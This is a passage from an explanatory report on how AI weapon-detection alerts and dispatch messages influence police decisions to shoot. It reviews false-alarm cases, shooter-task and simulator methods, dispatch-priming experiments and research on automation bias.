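No reviewer or dispatcher could have corrected this error, because there was no alert to review. The software gave officers no warning before the first shot. A later report of gunfire from someone in the building would have been correct, but it would not have relied on the cameras.

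### Which link failed

The table compares the seven cases. "Relay" means the passing of a message between people after the software has produced it.

| Case | What failed before police arrived | What officers were told | What officers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenwood, 2025 | Software and first reviewer; then relay, after a second review had caught the error | Suspicious person with a weapon | Drew guns, handcuffed and searched |
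| Parkville, 2025 | Software; role of the reviewers unclear | Omnilert alert at the school | Searched the building |
| Lawton Chiles, 2025 | Software and reviewer | Person with a suspected rifle | Searched the school |
| Chicago, 2024 | Probably the sensor software and reviewer | Gunfire at a location | Fired at an unarmed youth and missed |
| Aurora, 2020 | Matching of the plate to a record | Stolen vehicle | Drew guns and handcuffed |
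| Española, 2023 | Reading of the plate, according to the driver's lawyers | Stolen vehicle | Drew guns |
| Nashville, 2025 | Camera coverage, according to the company | Nothing from the software before the shooting | No alert to act on |

Better software would have helped in most of these cases, but at Kenwood the software's error had already been corrected. A more accurate detector would make such errors rarer, but it would not help officers in a patrol car learn that an alert had been cancelled.

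Officers could have caught some errors more easily than others. In Aurora and Española, they could have compared the car with the alert while still behind it, before confronting anyone. At Kenwood, Allen said the bag was in his pocket, and seeing his empty hands couldn't rule out a gun because he might have put it away. Officers had little way to check from a distance, and they found out by searching him at gunpoint.

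The officers at Kenwood, Aurora and Española drew their guns but didn't fire. An officer may draw a gun on weak evidence but still require strong evidence to shoot. However, an officer whose gun is already drawn can fire sooner if someone makes a sudden movement, with less time to see what is in the person's hand.

### Why the cases don't give a rate

Police shot nobody in the seven cases. Someone may still have been shot after a wrong AI threat alert in another case, and such a shooting could be hard to recognise in official records. If an officer had shot Allen, the police log could have described the call as "a suspicious person with a weapon", as it would after a call from a neighbour. A researcher searching a database of police shootings for "Omnilert" might not have found the case.

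The known cases are also an unusual sample. Kenwood became national news because it involved a teenager, a snack and drawn guns, and because his family spoke to reporters. If officers respond to an alert, see a man holding an umbrella and drive away, the news usually doesn't cover it. Successful alerts are poorly documented too. The Baltimore County councilman who asked for a review of the Kenwood incident said that school and police officials had shown him cases in which Omnilert helped prevent bad outcomes, but the joint statement doesn't describe any of them.

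Calculating a rate also requires the number of times police responded to an alert. Staff in Baltimore County have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 percent required a call to police. That means fewer than 20 calls if there were 2,000 alerts, or fewer than 90 if there were 9,000. Two false alarms that brought officers to a school within weeks of each other would be a large share of the first total but a modest share of the second. We can't tell from either total how often officers drew their guns.

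Even a complete record with no shootings might not be very reassuring. Suppose police responded to *n* independent false alarms without shooting anyone. If the chance of a shooting each time is *p*, the chance of none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives an upper limit for *p* of about 3/*n*. A hundred false alarms without a shooting would therefore be compatible with a rate of 3 percent, which would be appalling. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 false alarms, all properly recorded.

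To isolate the alert's effect, researchers would also need to compare officers who received it with similar officers who were sent to similar scenes but told something else or nothing. No police department's incident files contain that comparison, but an experiment can create it.

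## How do researchers measure the decision to shoot?

Most experiments on the decision to shoot use either a shooter task, in which people press buttons in response to photographs, or a use-of-force simulator, in which officers respond to life-size video with a training gun. In both, researchers can show the same man holding a gun or a phone, or change what participants hear before they see him. They then use errors and response times to work out why participants fired.

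### The shooter task

*The Police Officer's Dilemma* (Correll, Park and colleagues, 2002) introduced the task that most later studies have adapted. The participant sees one to four photographs of empty places, such as a park or a hotel entrance, each for between half a second and a second. A man then appears in the last scene, holding either a handgun or a harmless object (a can, camera, phone or wallet). The participant presses "shoot" if the man has a gun and "don't shoot" if he doesn't. The number and length of the empty scenes vary so that the participant can't predict when the man will appear.

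Participants earn 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for not shooting an unarmed man. They lose 20 points for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for not shooting an armed man. The scoring loosely imitates the stakes for an officer, who might be killed after missing a gun. It also encourages people to shoot. Half the men are armed, so someone who always pressed "shoot" would lose an average of 5 points per trial, while someone who always pressed "don't shoot" would lose 17.5.

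Participants also lose points if they respond too late. With a limit of 850 milliseconds (ms), students made errors on about 4 percent of trials. When Correll and colleagues cut the limit to 630 ms, the error rate rose to about 12 percent. That rate excludes six pictures that caused far more errors than the rest, including one of an unarmed man whom more than 90 percent of participants shot. Each had a misleading detail, such as a stripe on a man's shorts that could be mistaken for a gun because of where his arm was. Researchers can thus raise or lower the error rate by changing the time limit or the pictures.

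### What a simulator adds and loses

A simulator shows officers an encounter as it develops. In *Modeling Police Officers’ Deadly Force Decisions in an Immersive Shooting Simulator*, Pleskac, Cesario and colleagues tested 659 Milwaukee officers with videos averaging about 25 seconds. In one, dispatch reports a suspicious person looking into parked cars. The man tells the officer he is trying to find his wife's rental car, then reaches into his pocket. He pulls out either his identification or a gun, which he fires at the officer.

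In a video, the officer hears the man speak, watches him move and has time to form an impression before the man's hand comes out of his pocket. Researchers can also record more than the decision to fire. In their first eight videos, the Milwaukee officers took hold of their guns about 73 percent of the time, typically about 14 seconds after the video began.

A drawback of using videos is that each officer completes few trials. Milwaukee officers each completed at most 32, while participants in a shooter task often complete between 80 and 320. If 16 of an officer's 32 videos show an unarmed person, a single mistaken shot raises that officer's false alarm rate by about 6 percentage points. Officers also saw the same scenarios more than once and might have learned what to expect. When the researchers analysed only each officer's first exposure to a scenario, their results didn't change.

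### Signal detection theory

An officer who shoots many unarmed people in an experiment may be too ready to shoot, or may be bad at telling guns from phones. Researchers use signal detection theory to separate these explanations, comparing how often the officer shoots armed people (hits) with how often the officer shoots unarmed people (false alarms).

The theory assumes that people vary in how threatening they look to the officer. Armed people look more threatening on average, but the two groups overlap, and the officer shoots anyone who looks more threatening than the officer's decision threshold. Sensitivity, or d', is the distance between the averages of the two groups. The criterion, or c, is the position of the decision threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

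d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50 percent gives 0, higher rates give positive numbers and lower rates give negative ones. When c is zero, the person favors neither shooting nor holding fire. A negative c means a greater readiness to shoot.

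In an invented example, an officer sees 50 armed and 50 unarmed people, and shoots 45 of the armed and 10 of the unarmed. The hit rate is 0.90 (z = 1.28) and the false-alarm rate is 0.20 (z = −0.84). That gives a d' of 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12 and a c of −½ (1.28 − 0.84) = −0.22. The table adds two more invented sessions with the same officer.

| Session | Armed people shot, of 50 | Unarmed people shot, of 50 | d' | c |
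|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 45 | 10 | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| After a warning of a gun | 47 | 14 | 2.14 | −0.49 |
| No warning, but tired | 40 | 14 | 1.42 | −0.13 |

The officer shoots 14 unarmed people both after the warning and when tired, but for different reasons. After the warning, the officer tells guns from phones as well as before but is more willing to fire. When tired, the officer is worse at telling guns from phones and also fails more often to shoot people who are armed.

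The formulas don't give a finite score when someone makes no errors, because z of a zero rate is minus infinity. Correll, Park and colleagues (2007), in *Across the Thin Blue Line*, replaced a zero rate with 1/(2*n*), where *n* is the number of trials of that kind. An officer who shot none of 50 unarmed people would count as having shot 1 percent of them. This fix is sensible, but it makes the scores of very accurate officers depend partly on a convention. The study tested 237 officers and 127 civilians with the 850 ms limit. The average d' was about 3.5 for the officers and 3.2 for the civilians. The officers' average c was close to zero, while the civilians leaned slightly towards shooting.

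Researchers can't tell from a fall in c alone why someone became readier to shoot. A warning might make an officer expect a gun and so fire on weaker evidence. Or it might make every dark object look a little more like a gun, while the officer still needs as much apparent evidence as before. Either change increases both hits and false alarms, which lowers c.

### The diffusion model

The diffusion model can distinguish between these explanations because it uses response times as well as choices. It treats the decision as a build-up of noisy evidence that moves up towards "shoot" or down towards "don't shoot" until it reaches a boundary. The model has four parameters:

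| Parameter | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Starting point | How far the person leans towards either response before seeing the object |
| Drift rate | How strongly the evidence points to either response from moment to moment, once the object is in view |
| Boundary separation | How much evidence the person collects before choosing, which sets the balance between speed and accuracy |
| Non-decision time | Time spent on everything else, such as taking in the picture and moving a finger |

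Expecting a gun moves the starting point closer to "shoot". Seeing the object as a gun changes the drift rate. Put the "don't shoot" boundary at 0 and the "shoot" boundary at *a*, and let *s* be the starting point and *v* the drift rate. With random noise of a standard size, the chance of reaching "shoot" first is:

(1 − e^(−2*vs*)) / (1 − e^(−2*va*))

Suppose a hypothetical officer has an *a* of 1.2, an *s* halfway up at 0.6, and a *v* of 2 for guns and −2 for phones. The table compares this officer with two altered versions. In one, the starting point rises to 0.72. In the other, it stays at 0.6 but every object looks more like a gun, which adds 0.48 to both drift rates. The times in the table do not include non-decision time.

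| | No warning | Expects a gun | Sees objects as more gun-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed people shot | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| Unarmed people shot | 8% | 14% | 14% |
| Average time to shoot an unarmed person | 250 ms | 207 ms | 285 ms |
| Average time to decide against shooting an unarmed person | 250 ms | 288 ms | 285 ms |

The two altered officers make the same proportion of errors, so they have the same d' and c. They differ only in their response times. The officer who expects a gun makes mistaken shots quickly, because that officer needs less evidence to decide to shoot. The officer who sees phones as more gun-like takes just as long to make a mistaken shot as to hold fire correctly.

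This difference could affect how much a longer look helps in practice. If the warning only makes an officer expect a gun, seeing a phone still provides evidence against shooting that is as strong as before the warning, so more time should help a great deal. If the warning makes the phone look more like a gun to the officer, that evidence is weaker, and the same extra time would correct fewer mistakes.

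Real data are harder to interpret because several parameters can change at once. Harman, Zhang and Greening (2019) point out in *Basic Processes in Dynamic Decision Making* that evidence that builds slowly toward a low boundary can lead to much the same choices as evidence that builds quickly toward a high one. Fitting the model to one person often takes more than 2,000 trials per condition, far more than a shooter task provides. Researchers therefore estimate everyone's parameters together, so that each person's results help improve the estimates for the others. This makes the group averages more trustworthy than the estimates for any single officer.

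### Does the model measure what it should?

If the drift rate reflects what people see, making the object harder to see should lower it. Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson (2017) tested this in *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* by blurring the object in half the trials of a shooter task with 38 students. The drift rate for guns fell, as the model predicts, and students failed to shoot 13 percent of armed men when the object was blurred, compared with 9 percent when it was clear.

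Analyzing the same data with signal detection theory gave a misleading result. Blurring harmless objects slightly reduced mistaken shots, from 12 to 10 percent, probably because a phone looks less like a gun when it is blurred. Since hits and false alarms both fell, c rose and d' showed no clear change. This made the students appear more cautious, although the researchers had only made the objects harder to see.

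The researchers also compared boundary separation across four data sets with different time limits. People with more time should collect more evidence, and average boundary separation rose with the time limit, from 0.99 and 1.04 in the two studies with 630 ms to 1.10 with 750 ms and 1.36 with 850 ms. But drift rates were also stronger and non-decision times longer when people had more time. Different students took part in each study, so the time limit may not explain all of these differences.

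*How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot* (Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac, 2018) tested the starting point by changing the scoring in a task with a 650 ms limit. On a scale where 0.5 is neutral, the average starting point was 0.535 when the scoring rewarded shooting and 0.497 when it rewarded not shooting. The scoring also changed the drift rates, even though the pictures stayed the same.

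So the model's parameters respond in the expected direction, but one rarely changes without another changing too. In the same paper, however, a message that a man was armed moved the starting point away from "shoot", contrary to expectation.

In a simulator, officers pull a trigger to shoot and do nothing to hold fire, so nobody knows when they decided against shooting. The model therefore has to work without those times, which the invented example partly relied on. In the Milwaukee study, Pleskac and colleagues treated them as missing, and tested their method on simulated data with parameters they had chosen. The method could still distinguish a change in starting point from a change in drift rate, though it estimated the starting point slightly too low.

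The Milwaukee study found that the scenario and the suspect's behaviour influenced officers' decisions most. They did so before the object appeared, by changing how inclined officers were to shoot. Most AI threat alerts also arrive at this stage.

### Where accurate officers look

Eye trackers record where a person is looking many times a second, so they provide evidence that doesn't depend on a model of the decision. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* (Li and Cui, 2026) reviewed 15 eye-tracking studies and found that accurate decisions are associated with looking directly at the suspect's hands and anything in them.

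The clearest example in the review is Vickers and Lewinski's comparison of 11 elite officers with 13 rookies. Over the elite officers' last six glances of the encounter, the share directed at the object in the suspect's hand rose from 18 to 71 percent. The rookies often looked at their own guns instead. When the object was a phone, rookies shot in 61.5 percent of trials and elite officers in 18.2 percent.

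These groups differed in age and training as well as in where they looked. Martaindale's experiment is better evidence that looking at the object helps, because it randomly assigned 87 participants to practise identifying either guns or letters for 20 minutes. After practising, the gun group looked at the object sooner and more directly, and made an average of 0.48 errors, compared with 1.34 in the letter group.

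Officers can look in the right place and still shoot by mistake. Nieuwenhuys and colleagues made 36 officers anxious with a device that fired plastic pellets at them. Mistaken shootings rose from about 12 to 18 percent, but the main measures of where and how long officers looked didn't change. Mistaken shots came after about 380 ms, compared with 461 ms for correct ones. Li and Cui conclude that the officers began to shoot because they expected a gun, before properly checking for one. The timing supports this, but an eye tracker can't show what an officer took the object to be.

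Most of the studies were small, and all came from Europe or North America. Several used trainees or students instead of serving officers.

### What the results can say about the street

Police records rarely let researchers isolate a cause. Johnson and colleagues point out that a suspect's behaviour, clothes and location often vary together in real encounters. In an experiment, researchers can change one of these and hold the others constant to isolate its effect.

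Pressing a button is still a poor imitation of a police encounter. A participant in a shooter task has to choose within a second, while an officer can often step behind a car, shout an order or wait. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance, summarising work by simulator researchers, argues that button tasks offer limited insight into what officers do in the field. Johnson and colleagues left points out of their task because officers had told them that scoring trivialised the decision to shoot.

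In *The Reverse Racism Effect*, James, James and Vila (2016) criticize both field data and earlier laboratory work, and argue for realistic simulators. Simulators address part of the criticism because an officer has to watch a moving person and pull a trigger. But the officer still knows this is a test and nobody will die. Many simulator studies also use filmed scenes in which someone is about to pull out an object, because an hour of ordinary patrol would reveal almost nothing about shooting.

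Researchers can learn very little from simulator error rates about how often police make the same errors at work. The Milwaukee officers fired in 53 percent of trials, whereas almost all real police encounters end without a shot. To turn a simulator's error rate into a field rate, researchers would need to know how often officers meet a comparable scene, and nobody has a reliable figure for that. Suppose that 30 percent of officers shoot an unarmed man in a very ambiguous video, and that one real encounter in 100,000 is equally ambiguous. If officers behaved exactly as they do in the simulator, these scenes would lead to three mistaken shootings per million encounters.

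The choice of scenes also affects the results. In the Milwaukee study, the scenario accounted for about 19 percent of the variation in whether officers fired, the suspect for about 12 percent, and differences between officers for about 7 percent. The study had 659 officers but only eight scenarios, so its results generalize better to other Milwaukee officers watching the same videos than to the same officers watching new ones.

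Comparisons within an experiment should carry over to the street better than raw error rates do. If a warning makes officers more ready to shoot in a simulator, it probably does so on the street too, but the size of the effect is harder to predict. A warning is likely to matter most when the officer can't see the object clearly, and researchers choose ambiguous scenes for that reason. Their results may overstate the effect of a warning on an average call but be about right for the rare calls on which an officer could mistake a phone for a gun.

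## How much does being told that a person is armed change the decision?

In the most direct experiment, a false report of a gun raised the share of police officers who shot a man holding a phone from 28 to 62 percent. In another, a written warning that participants knew was sometimes wrong led to a smaller rise of 5 to 11 percentage points. Neither experiment used an AI threat alert, but such an alert usually reaches an officer as a few words from a dispatcher, and both experiments tested similar messages.

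### One call, three messages

Paul Taylor, a criminologist and former police officer, recruited 306 serving officers from 18 agencies in two states for *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*. Most were male patrol officers, with an average of 11 years in the job, according to Police1's *How ‘dispatch priming’ can drive some disastrous shooting decisions*.

Each officer had a laser training pistol and faced a blank simulator screen while a dispatcher described a possible trespass by an unfamiliar white man, who was walking around a house and looking in the windows. About a third of the officers heard nothing more. The rest heard an update on the way to the scene that the man either "appears to be holding a gun" or "appears to be talking on a cell phone". Taylor assigned the messages at random.

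The screen then showed a man who matched the description, facing the officer with his hand in his jacket pocket. After a few seconds he pulled his hand out quickly. About half the officers saw him point a phone at them as if to film them, and the others saw him point a handgun.

| What the officer heard | Shot the man with the phone | Shot the man with the gun |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 28% | 100% |
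| "Appears to be holding a gun" | 62% | 100% |
| "Appears to be talking on a cell phone" | 6% | 100% |

If Taylor divided the officers evenly among the groups, each percentage is based on about 50 people. Allowing only for chance, the true effect of the gun message could be anywhere from roughly 16 to 52 percentage points. Even 16 points would be a large effect for one short sentence.

Nearly all the officers whose message led them to expect a phone held their fire, although a stranger jerked something out of his pocket and pointed it at them. They relied on this reassuring report as heavily as other officers relied on the alarming one. In *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), a university press release, Taylor disagreed with some researchers who had supposed that officers always err on the side of their own safety.

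A wrong reassuring report could get an officer killed, but the experiment gives little information about that risk because every officer shot the man with the gun, whatever the message. The group that expected a phone had about 50 officers, so its true rate of failing to shoot could still be as high as 6 percent. Taylor noticed that officers in this group fired "much later" when the gun came out, but this was an informal observation. The experiment also couldn't show any benefit from a correct warning, because the officers who received no update all shot the armed man too.

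These results come from one call with one white suspect. All three groups saw the same man, so his race can't explain why they differed, but the message might have had a larger or smaller effect with a Black suspect. The scene was also deliberately ambiguous, and the message would probably matter less if the officer could see the phone clearly.

### Confirmation bias or a reasonable guess?

Taylor attributes the result to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that fits what one already thinks. An officer who expects a gun would interpret the fast hand movement as a draw and overlook signs that the object is a phone. Similar effects appear in perception research unrelated to police. Dunovan (2014) cites several earlier studies in which people performed worse when the evidence contradicted their expectations.

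The officers seemed unaware of any such effect. In Inlander's *Study*, a newspaper article about the experiment, Taylor recalled that officers often attributed their decision to the motion of the object coming out of the pocket. None mentioned the dispatcher. But officers in all three groups had seen the man make the same kind of movement, so that movement can't explain why one group shot ten times as often as another. After a real shooting, an investigator who relied on the officer's explanation might never learn that an alert had played a part.

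Still, a higher rate of shooting after a gun report doesn't prove bias. Suppose an officer thinks that one in ten men in this situation would pull a gun, and then catches a glimpse that is three times as likely if the object is a gun as if it isn't. The chance of a gun is now 25 percent. If a dispatcher's report had already raised the officer's estimate to six in ten, the same glimpse would raise it to 82 percent. Even if the report was wrong, the officer reasoned correctly from it. Officers are biased only if they give the report more weight than it deserves, or if it distorts what they see.

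Taylor counted a shot at any point in the phone video as an error. Some officers may have fired at the movement before they could see the phone, while others may have looked straight at it and mistaken it for a gun. Taylor's results can't separate the two cases.

### A warning that is right three times in four

Johnson and colleagues used the diffusion model to look for the difference in a shooter task. Their Study 1 tested 102 students and 51 officers from four police departments in the American Midwest.

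Before each picture, a line of text appeared for two seconds. It always gave the man's race and sex correctly, which seems to have removed a racial bias in the students' errors. On half the trials it also described him as armed. That description was correct 75 percent of the time, but participants knew only that it would "generally (but not always) be correct". They then had 650 ms to respond, and learned after each decision whether they had been right.

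Study 3 repeated the task with 118 students and about half of a new group of 100 officers. The other officers did the task without any messages.

| | Unarmed men shot, false "armed" warning | Unarmed men shot, no weapon warning | Armed men not shot, correct warning | Armed men not shot, no weapon warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, students and officers | 20.2% | 14.7% | 15.9% | 22.0% |
| Study 3, students | 29.2% | 18.5% | 18.9% | 32.9% |
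| Study 3, officers | 21.7% | 13.3% | 14.5% | 25.0% |

The warning made people in every group more ready to shoot, which improved their decisions when it was correct but worsened them when it was false. Officers made fewer errors than students, but the false warning still increased officers' mistaken shots by more than half in Study 3. Several officers and students said they had tried to ignore the warnings, but the results show that this didn't work.

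Only 25 percent of the men in the trials without a weapon warning were armed, so those trials are not a neutral comparison. Anyone who noticed the pattern could treat the missing warning as a sign that the man was harmless. The students in Study 3 also completed a block with no messages at all, in which half the men were armed. In that block, they shot 20.7 percent of unarmed men and failed to shoot 24.0 percent of armed men. Compared with that block, the false warning raised the share of unarmed men shot by 8.5 percentage points instead of 10.7.

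The missing warning had a larger effect on misses, raising them from 24.0 to 32.9 percent. Officers could make the same mistake with weapon detection if they come to expect an alert whenever there is a gun. They may relax too much when none arrives, even though the gun may have been out of the camera's view.

The warning system barely changed the overall share of unarmed men the students shot. A quarter of the unarmed men came with a false warning and the rest with none. From these figures, we can calculate that the students shot about 21.2 percent of unarmed men, compared with 20.7 percent without messages. But the system shifted the risk onto the men it wrongly described as armed.

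This near-balance depends on the warning having been right three times in four. If most alerts were wrong, as with the raw flags from school cameras, far more unarmed people would face the higher risk.

### An unexpected result in the model

The warning moved the starting point away from "shoot". On a scale from 0 to 1, the shift was about 0.07 for both groups in Study 1 and 0.04 to 0.07 in Study 3. Johnson and colleagues had expected the starting point to move towards "shoot", as it would for someone who simply expects a gun.

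Participants shot more unarmed men after a false warning because their drift rates also changed by enough to outweigh their more cautious start. After a correct warning, evidence from a gun pushed them towards "shoot" faster. After a false warning, evidence from a phone or wallet pushed them towards "don't shoot" more slowly. Drift rates changed by about 0.6 in Study 1, and by 0.9 for guns and 0.8 for harmless objects in Study 3.

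When given no warning, the hypothetical officer described earlier mistakenly shot 8 percent of unarmed people. Adding 0.6 to the drift rate doubles that to 16 percent. Also moving the starting point 0.07 away from "shoot" lowers it to 12 percent, so the more cautious starting point cancels about half of the increase.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that participants overcorrected. They knew the warning could be wrong and didn't want to shoot unarmed men, so they were inclined not to shoot before the picture appeared. The warning then affected how they looked at the object. They might have asked only whether it was a gun, instead of asking what it was as they might have without a warning. That would be confirmation bias, and it would explain why the warning influenced people who thought they had ignored it.

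The overcorrection part is a guess that the team didn't test. If it is right, the starting point should move towards "shoot" as the warning becomes more reliable, but the warning was 75 percent accurate in both studies. It also isn't clear why people correcting for a fallible warning would lean further from "shoot" than they did on trials where most men were unarmed. A simple fault in the model is a less likely explanation, because when the team simulated 100 sets of data with a known difference in starting point, the model detected it in 85 of them.

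The drift rate may also reflect more than what people saw. In Study 2, changing only the points for shooting moved drift rates by 1.1 for guns and 0.7 for harmless objects, about as much as a warning did. Changing the points doesn't make a phone look like a gun, so the drift rate may include some readiness to shoot that builds up while a person is looking. That makes the evidence for confirmation bias weaker than it first appears.

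Either way, a longer look should still help, because even after a false warning the evidence from a phone pointed towards holding fire.

### Why the two effects differ in size

A false report of a gun raised the rate of mistaken shootings by 34 percentage points in Taylor's simulator and by 8 points among the officers in Johnson's Study 3. The gap is partly due to Taylor's officers making more mistakes without a warning. The relative increases were closer, with Taylor's officers shooting 2.2 times as many unarmed men after the false report and Johnson's shooting 1.6 times as many.

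The scenes were also very different. Johnson's participants saw a photograph with the object already in the man's hand. Taylor's officers saw a man quickly pull his hand from a pocket and point something at them, and had to judge whether he was attacking as well as what he was holding. Pleskac and colleagues similarly point out that a gun alone determines the correct response in shooter tasks, while on the street it is only one part of the threat an officer has to judge. A dispatcher's report probably has more influence when the movement is ambiguous.

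Trust in the warnings probably mattered too. People in the shooter task each received 20 or 40 false warnings and saw after every response whether it was correct, so they could learn to discount later warnings. Taylor's officers heard a single report, in the form they were used to acting on at work, and had no indication that it might be wrong.

No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributes. Taylor's figure is the better guide for an alert that comes over the radio as "man with a gun", at least when the officer can't see the object clearly. An officer who receives alerts on a phone every day and finds that most are wrong is more like Johnson's participants. But many officers will receive too few alerts to learn how reliable they are.

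### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of Taylor's experiment as of December 2026. Potts, Hawken and colleagues (2022) made the closest attempt in *Virtual reality for law enforcement training*, testing 77 volunteers at a policing conference. The volunteers wore headsets and carried a controller shaped like a gun. They answered a call about an unknown man acting strangely, who turned out to have either a gun or a phone. A priming message beforehand did not significantly change their responses. Police made more accurate decisions than the other volunteers.

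This result should lower our confidence in Taylor's figure only a little. Only 49 percent of the volunteers worked in law enforcement. If the researchers divided everyone evenly among the four combinations of message and object, about 19 people saw the phone after a message and 19 saw it without one. With groups that small, an effect as large as Taylor's would fail to reach statistical significance more than 40 percent of the time, and an effect the size of Johnson's would almost never reach it.

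*Implicit Attitudes, Explicit Attitudes, and Priming* (Forepaugh, 2020), a thesis based on realistic simulations, supports the same general conclusion. It found that the threat in the dispatch message mattered more to the decision than the suspect's race. *"Engineering Resilience" Into Split-Second Shoot/No Shoot Decisions* (Taylor, 2021) reports a simulator experiment with 313 officers, but it varied where they pointed their guns, not what they had been told. The 62 percent figure therefore still comes from one group of about 50 officers watching one video.

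### Tamir Rice, John Crawford and others

Police have killed people after false reports in circumstances similar to Taylor's scenario. Police1 describes a case in which the first officer to arrive at a call about someone "brandishing a knife" killed a man who approached with a pen. In another case, officers answering a call about an elderly man "brandishing a revolver" killed him when he pulled a wooden crucifix from his pocket.

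In November 2014, a Cleveland police officer fatally shot Tamir Rice, who was 12, within seconds of arriving at the scene. Rice had been playing with an airsoft pistol, a replica that fires plastic pellets. The officer had heard that a Black male on the swings was pointing a gun at people. The caller had also said that the pistol was "probably fake" and that Rice was "probably a juvenile", but the dispatcher did not pass on either remark.

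The message may also have affected how the officers approached. Gillooly (2019) points out that high-priority calls prepare officers for danger and also bring more police cars and faster driving. Officers who arrive at speed and stop close to a suspect have less time to notice that he is a child.

John Crawford died in a Walmart in Beavercreek, Ohio, three months before Rice. He was carrying an air rifle from the store's shelves, and the officers had heard that he had a real firearm.

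Unlike a phone, the objects that Rice and Crawford had were made to look like guns. An officer who had received no report might have shot them too, so we can't know from either death how much the report contributed. In both cases, though, the officers had been told there was a gun, and they would have found it hard to tell by looking whether it was real. A gun-detecting camera could easily mistake a replica for a real gun too.

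Officers often have information about whether a person is armed before they shoot. Using The Guardian's database of people killed by police, Johnson and colleagues estimated that dispatchers had given officers some information in 64 percent of cases, and information about whether the person was armed in 55 percent. The researchers don't say how often this information was wrong, but the director of a Michigan 911 centre told them that callers sometimes invent a weapon to make the police come faster.

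## Do people follow a machine's advice when deciding whether to shoot?

People tend to follow a machine's advice when they are unsure what they saw and ignore it when they are confident. In one experiment on simulated killing, students changed their answer in 58 percent of the cases where a robot disagreed with them, although the robot's answers were random. In another, AI labels on a video had no detectable effect on whether officer cadets fired correctly. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have given police officers an AI weapon alert before they decided whether to shoot. The evidence comes from students, soldiers and cadets, and from police officers making other kinds of decisions.

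Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers call it an error of commission when an officer shoots a man holding a phone because an alert warned of a gun, and an error of omission when an officer overlooks a gun because no alert arrived.

People can also reject a machine's advice when it is right, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and fired.

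### A robot that guessed

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) put 135 students through a simulated drone mission with 12 targets. For each target, the student saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 650 ms each, all marked with either an enemy or a civilian symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to remember which one it had. To make the students take the task seriously, the researchers showed them images of children and of the damage from a drone strike.

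After the student's first answer, a humanoid robot disagreed half the time, regardless of who was right. The student then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. Students almost always kept their answer when the robot agreed. When it disagreed, they switched 58.3 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent. Because the robot disagreed on only half the targets, accuracy across the whole mission fell by about 9 percentage points.

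A second experiment, with 423 American adults online, found an even larger effect. Participants switched in 67.3 percent of disagreements, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent. One version of the robot had no face and showed its verdicts in a text box, much as an AI threat alert might appear on a phone. People still switched in 65.1 percent of disagreements with it, so a humanlike manner was not the main reason they switched.

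Switching was reasonable given what participants believed, though Holbrook and colleagues call it overtrust. Nobody told participants whether their answers were right, so they couldn't check the robot's record. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. Suppose someone is right 72 percent of the time and believes the robot is right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, that person should expect the robot to be right in about 61 percent of their disagreements, and should therefore switch. A robot that good would disagree with them four or five times in 12, so participants couldn't tell from six disagreements that it was guessing.

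The mistake was assuming that the robot was competent. An officer could easily make the same assumption about weapon detection software if a school district has bought it and the police have agreed to respond to its alerts.

In the first experiment, participants who gave way to the machine's advice had rated their confidence in their first answer at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who held firm. In both experiments, people were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so wrong advice to attack had somewhat less influence than wrong advice to hold back.

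### Labels with no detectable effect

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024 (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each cadet played a gunner protecting colleagues with a remote-controlled weapon and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each. A stranger carried a rifle or a camera in one series of clips, and a gun or a phone in the other. The cadet could fire by clicking the mouse, but only after positively identifying hostile intent.

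Some clips had boxes and labels like those that object-recognition software produces, and the labels were sometimes wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels significantly changed how often cadets made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted their own senses.

In the camera clips, those senses often misled the cadets. If the team used a standard logit model, we can estimate the error rates from its published coefficients. In the sharper clips, the baseline of 0.84 and the camera effect of −1.72 add up to −0.88, which corresponds to a 29 percent chance of a correct decision, 1/(1 + e^0.88). Cadets therefore shot the man with the camera about 71 percent of the time in the sharper clips and about 86 percent of the time in the blurrier ones, so the labels could have corrected many mistakes. In the other series, cadets were right about 87 percent of the time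 or more, so the labels could hardly have helped.

The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. Given the standard error, the true rate of correct decisions for correctly labeled clips from the sharper camera could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 38 percent, around the average of 29. The experiment could have missed a shift of 8 percentage points, the size of the effect a false warning had on the officers in Johnson's Study 3. It would probably have detected an effect as large as the 34 points in Taylor's dispatch experiment.

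### Why the results differ

The symbol had vanished before the robot gave its opinion, so the students had to weigh its answer against a weak memory. The cadets, however, could still see the man on the screen while they decided. Their errors with the camera suggest that whether people take advice depends more on their confidence in their own judgment than on their accuracy, because someone who is confidently wrong sees no reason to look for help.

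The students and the cadets also received the advice at different points. The robot contradicted an answer the student had just given, and the student then had to answer again, which made the disagreement hard to overlook and invited a change of mind. The cadets' labels were on the screen from the start, and nobody asked the cadets to respond to them. Some students may have switched their answers to be agreeable, but those who rated the robot as more intelligent switched more often, so politeness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

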